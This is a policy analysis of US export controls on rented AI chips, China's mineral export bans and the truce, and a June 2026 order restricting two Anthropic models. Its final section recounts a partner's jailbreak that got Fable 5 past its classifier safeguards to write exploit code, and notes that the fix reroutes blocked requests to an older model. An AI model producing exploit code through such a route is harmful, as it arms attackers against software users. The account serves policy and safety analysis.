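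VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributes the rule to the scandal. The scandal probably explains the timing, but the idea was older, since the House had passed a bill on remote access in January. Listing a company restricts its future supplies, so it has limited effect on one that already has its chips. Malaysia has promised to go further and tell data centres not to host or serve the listed companies.

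### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates two main licence requirements, one based on which country receives the chips and the other on who uses them.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says the risk of diversion there is higher than normal, and it can add other countries. It will judge applications case by case, partly on how well the country enforces export controls and works with BIS. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The report must list the parties, destination, product, total processing performance and quantity, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote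 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The second requirement applies to data centres in any foreign country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP in total. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips,

or 333 of the newer B200s. By comparison, the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3 had a combined TPP of about 32 million. 760 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would need about seven and a half months to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. The threshold therefore leaves room for research, small models and modest services, but makes it slow to train a large model.

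BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between two buildings. It also counts indirect use, so a company in Singapore that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese customer can trigger the requirement. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Singapore company can also trigger it by providing its models to a Chinese company. This could affect ordinary software businesses with Chinese clients, depending on how BIS applies the requirement.

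American companies are exempt only from the first requirement. An American cloud company can bring chips into its Malaysian data centre without a licence for Malaysia, but it needs a licence to rent chips totalling more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

Another exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. A Chinese video app could rent chips abroad to choose which clips to show, provided the supplier reports the arrangement and the system does nothing else. It could not use the exemption to generate clips. The distinction will be hard to check from outside, because the same chips can do both.

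### Duties on data centres

Suppliers have to find out whom a data centre serves, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control its customers. If the operator will not tell them, that is a warning sign they have to resolve before shipping. An operator that later starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies needs a licence itself. Operators that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

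BIS has a legal problem because the chips are already abroad and do not move when a new customer logs in. It therefore treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer" of the chips within the country, which export law covers. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law, so a data centre that challenged the rule could argue that BIS asked Congress for this power and did not get it.

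BIS also now claims that some earlier rentals were illegal, because its rules always required a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power or had bought the chips through somebody else. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and the claims are hard to reconcile with BIS's long-standing advice about cloud services.

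The legal doubts may matter little in practice, because an operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply whatever a court might decide. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a worse status under its export rules for governments that tolerate evasion.

How strict the rule is in practice depends on licensing. BIS presumes denial for applications to sell Blackwell chips to China, but decides case by case whether a data centre may rent them to the same Chinese customers. The administration can therefore approve large rentals without changing the rule. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would reduce that discretion by banning remote access to the most advanced chips.

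The rule also tightens checks on the designers of advanced chips made by foundries, who will need to be approved or authorised by BIS before some shipments. This should make it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a designer in another country. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized", so those without prior approval face immediate disruption.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Beijing respond

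Neither Singapore nor Malaysia has said it will resist the US controls. Singapore wants "trusted access" for legitimate companies and is discussing with Washington how to arrange it. Its energy and trade ministry and its digital ministry said they would act against companies that break Singapore's laws, according to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls*. Singapore has much to lose from a dispute because about 6,000 American companies operate there.

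Malaysia has more data-centre business at risk. The industry has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, expects Malaysia to lose more than any other country in South-East Asia. Its worst case combines a six-month disruption with delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction. Even that would reduce growth in 2027 by only 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia's economy grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

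Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani has told data centres to comply. But he said he had yet to see documents proving that tenants of Malaysian data centres had re-exported chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Malaysia is checking customs records and investigating Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Johari also wants Washington to name the companies that plan to bring in chips, so that Malaysian officials can monitor them.

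They cannot yet do this well. Johari's ministry does not yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government plans to make operators disclose the controlled chips they import, but does not expect to introduce its data-centre bill until 2027. Some operators may not know who uses the chips either, because they provide only the building, power and cooling, while their tenants install the servers and rent them out. Confidentiality agreements also bind most operators, says Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research. The November rule therefore requires suppliers to collect information that the government, and in some cases the data centre, does not have.

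The exemption for American companies will probably shift ownership of the region's computing power towards them. A Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a licence that an American competitor operating in Malaysia does not need, so investors have reason to prefer the American company. American owners are also easier for US authorities to investigate. But Malaysia would then host the chips and supply the electricity while having less say over who may use them.

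Beijing condemned the rule the day after its release. The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two countries' leaders, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule gives Chinese developers another reason to switch to domestic chips. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, but Singh reports that other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's software for training.

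### Checking where a chip is

A rule against diversion is easier to enforce if officials can locate a chip after delivery. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 and now part of the planned defence package, would require this for exports of advanced chips. Under the original text, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to ensure that each chip had a way to verify its location before export. The exporter would have to report credible evidence that a chip had gone to another location or user, or had been tampered with. Lawmakers have since circulated revised versions, so the final terms may differ.

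The location check would not need a satellite receiver. A server in a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and no signal can go faster. If the signed reply arrives after 10 thousandths of a second, the chip is at most

300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres

away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore this quickly cannot be in Shenzhen. Signals in cables travel more slowly than this and seldom take a straight path, so the real distance is usually much shorter. The method could not reliably tell Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, but it does not need to if the aim is to keep chips out of China.

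A slow reply proves much less, because the cause could be a congested network rather than a distant chip. Officials would need to repeat the test and then inspect the data centre to avoid accusing innocent customers. Chips that are switched off or disconnected cannot reply. It is therefore easier to confirm that a chip is where it should be than to find a missing one.

The cost of location verification depends on how much new hardware it needs. Existing chips have some of the security features, and timing servers are cheap compared with a data centre full of GPUs. Designing a new mechanism into the silicon would take years and could delay products, so the 180-day deadline is realistic only for methods that work with current chips. Nvidia had developed optional location software by December 2025, and in November 2026 it announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify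 where its chips are. These steps weaken the argument that checks are impractical, but they don't resolve who should pay for them.

The security objection is stronger against some designs than others. Nvidia argued in 2025 that building hidden controls or a "kill switch" into a chip would give hackers a weakness to exploit. A check that only answers timed messages can work without being able to turn the chip off or read a customer's data, but it relies on a secret key and on software that customers cannot easily alter. A flaw in either could affect many data centres at once.

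Customers also have to believe that the mechanism does nothing else. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown risks in the H20. Nvidia denied building such features into its chips. Buyers elsewhere may have similar doubts, since a location requirement gives Washington more of the surveillance power that Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. Publishing the design and letting outside experts test it would help. Letting the host country or an independent body control the timing servers would also help, although US officials might then trust the results less.

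Location checks would not detect remote access, because a chip in Johor that a company in Beijing uses over the internet is at the location declared in its export papers. BIS still has to rely on the data centre's customer records to find that kind of use.

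## China's export controls on critical minerals

China dominates the supply of several minerals used in chips, optical cables and chipmaking machines. It began requiring licences to export them in 2023, and from December 2024 to November 2025 it banned sales of some of them to the United States. Many of its rules resemble the American controls that provoked them. China has suspended the ban and its broadest rare-earth controls under a trade truce that runs until January 2027.

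### What the minerals do

An AI processor is mostly silicon, which these rules do not cover. The controlled minerals matter more for the equipment around the processor and for the factories that make processors.

Manufacturers combine gallium with arsenic or nitrogen to make semiconductors that emit light or handle high voltages better than silicon. In a data centre, gallium arsenide lasers send signals along short cables between servers, and gallium nitride chips convert electricity. Integrated circuits account for 73 percent of American gallium use, according to the US Geological Survey's annual summary *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026).

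Germanium keeps light inside the core of an optical fibre. Chipmakers also use germane, a gas containing germanium, to grow layers of silicon-germanium in advanced transistors. Antimony has the least to do with AI. Chipmakers add traces of it to silicon to change how it conducts electricity, but its main US uses are flame retardants, lead batteries and ammunition (Klochko 2026, *Antimony*).

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Neodymium magnets drive the motors that position wafers in chipmaking machines, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnets strong when they get hot. Yttrium compounds protect the inside of etching machines from the plasma that cuts the wafer.

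### Why refining is the chokepoint

The shares below come from Schnebele, Klochko, Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, and Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, all for the Geological Survey.

| Mineral | China's share of world output, 2025 | US net import reliance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium (primary metal) | 99% | 100% |
| Germanium | largest producer, share unknown | over 50% |
| Antimony (mined) | 36% | 91% |
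| Rare earths (mined) | 69% | 67% |

Gallium ore is not scarce. Refineries extract gallium as a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, and bauxite contains about 50 parts per million. The United States uses 19,000 kilograms of gallium a year. If a refinery could recover all of it, that would take

19,000 ÷ 0.00005 = 380 million kilograms

of bauxite, less than a thousandth of what the world mines each year. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016, when Chinese gallium was cheap. Schnebele estimates that they and a few other countries still have idle plants able to make 100,000 kilograms a year, five times what America uses. But China can make 1.6 million kilograms, nearly twice current world output, so anyone who restarts a plant risks a flood of cheap Chinese metal.

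Rare earths are harder to refine because separating such similar metals takes hundreds of chemical steps. China mined about 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in aktiencheck.de's *Seltene Erden* (2026). The United States is the second-largest miner, but no American company produced heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, in sustained commercial quantities in 2025. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) reports that all the terbium the United States imported from 2021 to 2024 came from China.

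China depends on other countries for some of its antimony ore. Its imports of the ore more than tripled in the first five months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Langford (2026) in the mining magazine Skillings. China's leverage comes from its smelters and refineries, which process both foreign and domestic ore.

### From licences to a ban

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has often acted within days of a new foreign chip control. It announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium exports on 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rule on immersion lithography machines. It announced requirements for graphite on 20 October, three days after BIS tightened its limits on AI chips. The announcement on antimony came in August 2024, according to Global Trade Alert, a trade policy tracker.

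On 2 December 2024, BIS issued its package of export controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools. MOFCOM responded the next day with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which prohibited exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to the US armed forces or for military purposes. The notice also banned, "in principle", all exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. It threatened legal action against companies in any country that passed such goods on to Americans, a threat that did not appear in earlier Chinese rules, according to Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US*.

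China introduced its rare-earth controls in April 2025 in response to the tariffs Trump had announced on most of the world. It required export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, whatever the destination. On 29 September BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company. Ten days later, on 9 October, China added five more rare earths and claimed control over some goods made abroad.

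Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China then suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026 and the ban on sales to the United States until 27 November 2026. As those dates approached, it extended the first suspension to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026) and the second to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

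The suspensions leave much of the system intact. Exporters still need licences, and the ban on sales to the US military continues, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The April 2025 controls also stayed in place. The US government announced in November 2025 that China would issue general licences, which cover repeated shipments, and that this would in effect end those controls. But by December China had issued these licences only to selected exporters, according to Johnston's *Yttrium* (2026).

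### American rules in Chinese form

The legal basis for China's controls is the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), which took effect two days before the ban on sales to the United States. Trivium China (2024), a research firm, wrote that the regulation "takes inspiration from Washington's long-arm jurisdiction". The similarity is clearest in the October notice on foreign-made goods, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (MOFCOM, 2025).

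| US instrument | Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|
| Commerce Control List | One national list of dual-use items |
| Entity List | A control list of foreign organisations |
| Rule on foreign goods with more than a minimal share of US parts | Licences for listed foreign goods if Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of their value |
| Foreign direct product rule | Licences for listed foreign goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
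| Affiliates Rule | Refusal, in principle, for subsidiaries at least 50% owned by a listed company |
| Presumption of denial | Refusal "in principle" for military users and uses |
| 2022 limits on factories making 16/14-nanometre processors or 128-layer flash memory | Case-by-case review for uses in making processors of 14 nanometres or less, or memory of 256 layers or more |

The notice also required case-by-case review for research on AI "with potential military uses", which could describe almost any large model.

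The American threshold for US content is 25 percent for most goods sent to China. China's threshold was 0.1 percent, so a Dutch company sending a $10,000 motor unit to a toolmaker in South Korea would have needed a Chinese licence if the unit contained $10 of the listed rare earths. MOFCOM could hardly have inspected such sales itself, so it required each seller to give the next buyer a written declaration of the Chinese content. Applicants also had to document the final user and use. These requirements would have let China trace foreign supply chains, much like the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman describe.

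MOFCOM suspended the clauses on foreign-made goods in November 2025, before they were due to start on 1 December. Only the clause on Chinese-made goods that foreign companies resell to a third country took effect, and it lasted about a month.

### What the leverage achieved

The best-supported US concession is the one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which was part of the Busan truce and was exchanged for the suspension of China's October controls. Washington also halved a 20 percent tariff that it had linked to the fentanyl trade. China had additional leverage because it had stopped buying American soybeans, but the speed of the deal suggests that minerals mattered most. Trump first responded to the October controls by threatening an extra 100 percent tariff, but agreed to the truce three weeks later.

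China's mineral controls probably also helped reopen H20 sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the administration had made the chip part of its deal with China on magnets. The evidence is weaker for the H200, because Trump allowed its sale after the truce and officials gave other reasons.

Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, adds that in February 2026 the Pentagon withdrew an updated list of alleged Chinese military companies under White House pressure. This was at most a delay, since Alibaba and Tencent are on the list today. Triolo, a consultant who is critical of US chip controls, expects the mineral controls to constrain American action against China for a decade. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips and the planned defence bill make that forecast look too strong.

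The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony achieved much less than the rare-earth controls. It lasted 11 months, and BIS kept the chip controls that had provoked it. Fishman's conditions for a chokepoint help explain the difference. Carmakers and weapons makers could not quickly replace Chinese magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it ran short of them. American buyers of gallium and antimony found other ways to get them.

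### How buyers got round the ban

The ban covered most of 2025, but American imports of two of the three metals rose that year, according to the Geological Survey. The antimony prices below are for the metal.

| Product | US imports, 2024 | US imports, 2025 | Average price, 2024 | Average price, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal | 11,000 kg | 25,000 kg | $439/kg | $580/kg |
| Germanium metal | 21,000 kg | 7,000 kg | $1,991/kg | $4,100/kg |
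| Antimony oxide | 24,000 t | 39,000 t | $10.24/lb | $25/lb |

Japan and Russia, the only primary producers of gallium outside China, made about 9,000 kilograms between them in 2025, so at least 16,000 kilograms of American imports must have come from Chinese production, recycling or old stocks. Canada, Japan and Germany refine or trade gallium and were already major suppliers to the United States, so Chinese metal could reach America through them. Some of that metal may have left China before the ban, and importing it would not count as evasion.

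The antimony figures suggest the same thing. In 2025, America imported oxide containing more than half as much antimony as all the mines outside China produced, and some of those mines send their ore to Chinese smelters. From 2021 to 2024, China supplied two-thirds of American oxide imports. Re-export through third countries probably explains much of the increase, though the Klochko figures do not show the route.

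China made the germanium ban work by cutting exports to almost every country. It exported 36,656 kilograms of the metal in the first nine months of 2023 and only 7,520 in the same months of 2025, according to Tolcin, so third countries had little to re-export. This also hurt Chinese producers, whose stocks doubled in 2025 while output rose 9 percent, according to Asian Metal's *Germanium Industry Annual Report 2025*.

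High prices alone do little harm to chipmakers because they need so little of these metals. US imports of gallium metal were worth about $15 million in 2025. A shortage would cost far more. USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* estimated that a complete ban on exports of both metals could reduce US output by $3.4 billion, though that is only about 0.01 percent of the economy.

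### Stockpiles and new refineries

The truce gave foreign buyers time to prepare. Langford reports that makers of flame retardants used it to rebuild their antimony stocks, and in early 2026 the US government announced Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals. Official plans for magnets have been small. The government's list of possible purchases for the 2025 fiscal year included 450 tonnes of neodymium magnet material. American demand is around 48,000 tonnes a year, by an estimate cited in *Seltene Erden*, so this would last

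450 ÷ 48,000 × 365 = about 3.4 days.

It would last much longer if the government kept it for weapons, which use a small fraction of the total.

New refining is furthest from solving the problem for the materials over which China has the most leverage. American production of these magnets was 300 tonnes in 2025, according to the same page. The Pentagon has lent $150 million for a plant in California to separate heavy rare earths, and Johnston lists other projects in Malaysia and Brazil. Gallium needs less new capacity. A $29.9 million Pentagon award is funding a demonstration plant in Louisiana, and companies have announced other gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea.

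The truce may slow these projects. A new refinery is worth more if China cuts off exports, and less if Chinese metal stays cheap and available. Investors cannot plan for either when the truce is extended two months at a time, which is a good reason for governments to guarantee prices or purchases.

### Why Beijing extended the pause

On 24 November 2026, eight days after BIS issued its rule on rented chips, China extended the suspension of its ban. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) notes that MOFCOM, which had threatened countermeasures, could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension lapse.

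Chinese officials seem to distinguish Trump from the rest of his government. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told a newspaper that US agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued in a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV that Trump is Xi's best protection against further controls, and that reimposing the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce. Xi also wants stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

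Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called Trump's support for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia "a huge victory" for China, but thought Beijing had probably already planned the extension. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University also rejects the idea that the extension was a reward. He thinks China kept the chip dispute separate from the truce and retained "a re-escalation switch".

China also had little to lose by waiting. The effect of the chip rule depends on how strictly BIS enforces it. A ban that had been so widely evaded in 2025 would have been a weak reply, and it would have put at risk China's tariff relief under the truce. The day after the extension, Washington proposed new tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity, including 20 percent on Chinese goods. China called for talks and reserved the right to respond, according to VOA.

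Trump and Xi are due to meet again at December's G20 summit in Miami. If they do not extend the truce, the October 2025 rare-earth controls, including China's claim of authority over foreign-made goods, could return on 10 January, and the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony could return on 27 January. Both dates fall before 17 February, when data centres already renting large numbers of chips to Chinese companies must have a US licence. Beijing will therefore have to decide whether to use its strongest controls before it knows how much computing power China will lose under the American rule.

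## The US order of June 2026 restricting Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to require a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Unlike chips and minerals, which cross borders as goods and can be stopped at the factory or the port, the models stay on Anthropic's servers when customers abroad use them. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. The department dropped the requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a safeguard and promised the government earlier access to future models.

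### Three days on the market

Anthropic had kept its first Mythos model from the public because it was so good at hacking, and offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In April 2026 the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

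Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was available to the public. Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests to Fable and block the answers. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

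The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The order also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

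The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Licence requirement | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Partial exemption | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Requirement ends | No customers until the next day | Approved US organisations |
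| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

According to Tech Policy Press, the exemption of 26 June covered the organisations listed in an annex to Lutnick's second letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The more dangerous model came back first, which makes sense because the government could check a short list of users but not the whole public. Department spokesman Benno Kass said officials had worked to keep America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026).

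### What officials feared

The one reason Lutnick gave in the first letter was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries the Reuters report. He did not explain how those services would use them or what evidence he had.

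David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a fuller account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares with Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said the company refused.

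The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only minor flaws, not the exploit code. The company later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that all eight produced the same demonstration.

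Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test because the other models were available. If the result is right, the order did not keep this particular ability from anyone, including China.

The fix also suggests that the reported technique was not very dangerous. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99 percent of cases, and Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8 has its own safeguard against such requests, the fix only moved the task to another model.

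Other explanations for the order come only from press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm this to Congress in July and said the department had acted on its evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Semafor reported that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports*. AInauten's *Encryption, spyware, and now Mythos* mentions the South Korean company SK Telecom's access to Mythos as another reported trigger.

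If officials doubted some of the partners with access to Mythos 5, as the reports suggest, that would explain why the order restricted the model. The jailbreak of Fable does not explain this, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards to get round and went only to chosen partners. If officials were worried about a company in South Korea, they may also have deliberately left out an exemption for allies.

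Politics may have played a part. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which is consistent with either a campaign against one company or a hurried response to a report about one model.

### A licence requirement by private letter

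Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish it or invite comments. BIS sent Nvidia such letters in 2025 about products for China (HSF Kramer, 2026). Kessler told Congress that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The letters are useful when a public rule would take too long, but other companies cannot learn from a private letter what would bring the same restriction on them.

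The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows is-informed letters when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person in every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before.

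Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether he had held the consultation and given the public notice that the act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence he had, whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

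The restriction on foreigners inside the United States relied on the "deemed export" doctrine. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Suppose a chip company in California needs a licence to send a design to China but not to Britain. It also needs a licence to show the design to a Chinese engineer on its staff, but not to a British one. The June letter removed the distinction between countries, so the company would have needed a licence for the British engineer as well.

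### Does using a model export it?

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and chatting with a model probably does not count as one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS has usually treated a release as the transfer of something that reveals the technology, such as source code. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release.

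BIS had also advised, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act was meant to close that gap. The November rule on rented chips at least concerned physical objects abroad, whereas in Fable's case no object had left Anthropic's control.

Rozenshtein considers three things the government could have been trying to control:

- The model's weights are the clearest case, and the AI Diffusion Rule had covered them. But ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.
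- The model's answers could count as technology if they contained information necessary to use controlled goods or software, such as tools for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking dangerous answers. It would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.
- Access to the running model is what Lutnick actually restricted, and it has the least support in earlier practice.

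The Commerce Department's best argument for controlling access is probably distillation, in which a developer asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay in the Harvard Law Review replies that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though programmers can similarly work out source code from it. The essay describes that process as difficult and inefficient.

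The comparison understates how practical distillation is. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $40 per million tokens of answers for a later model in the series. A billion tokens would therefore cost

1,000 × 40 = $40,000,

which is very little for a large developer. Anthropic can try to detect such customers and block them, and a model trained on the answers would copy only some of Fable's abilities. But the argument supports limits on bulk use better than a ban on a student in Paris asking a single question.

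Anthropic could also have cited the exemption for widely disseminated software, but this would have been awkward to combine with the argument that users never receive the software.

The courts may never rule on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's legal authority. The department withdrew the requirement a week later, so a judge could dismiss the case as moot. The government would then be free to use the same legal theory to restrict another model.

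### What users and allies lost

The order probably did little direct harm to most users abroad. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few businesses can have depended on it, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed online. Because Anthropic shut the model down for Americans too, foreign companies did not fall behind American ones. A longer ban, enforced by a working nationality check, would have harmed them much more.

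Defenders against cyberattacks lost more, because the models they used to find flaws became unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss held back the cyber capabilities of US allies. The allies' organisations also waited longest for access. The 26 June exemption covered organisations in the United States, and on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for Glasswing's international partners, even though the licence requirement had ended. The government apparently kept some influence over who got Mythos 5 without a legal order.

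The order applied equally to allies and adversaries. The Spectator Australia's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026) criticised it for treating users in London, Tokyo and Berlin as equally dangerous. Even the AI Diffusion Rule had exempted close allies. Britain had a particular reason to object, because its AI Security Institute had helped test the model that British citizens could no longer use.

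Within days Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were due at the G7 meetings in Evian, France, among leaders whose citizens the order had cut off. The order angered Europeans, according to an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. Another CEPA article calls doubts about the United States as a partner and its companies as suppliers "justified". The privacy association IAPP linked the "kill switch" to calls for more technological sovereignty. Foreign customers had always faced the risk of such a cut-off, but until June they could treat it as theoretical.

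### Was a sudden halt justified?

The best reason for such an order is that it can stop access quickly. If an attacker uses a model to find a flaw in a bank's software, withdrawing the model later does not take away that knowledge. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for stopping access first and arguing about the technical merits afterwards. The halt gave Anthropic and the government 18 days to examine the Amazon report and build the new classifier. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to act voluntarily, officials needed some way to force the company to act.

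Amodei accepts that the government should have such a power. Two days before the letter, he called for mandatory testing by outside experts for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the government to be able to block models that failed, with protection against arbitrary or political decisions. Anthropic objected that the June order lacked a transparent process and an adequate technical basis.

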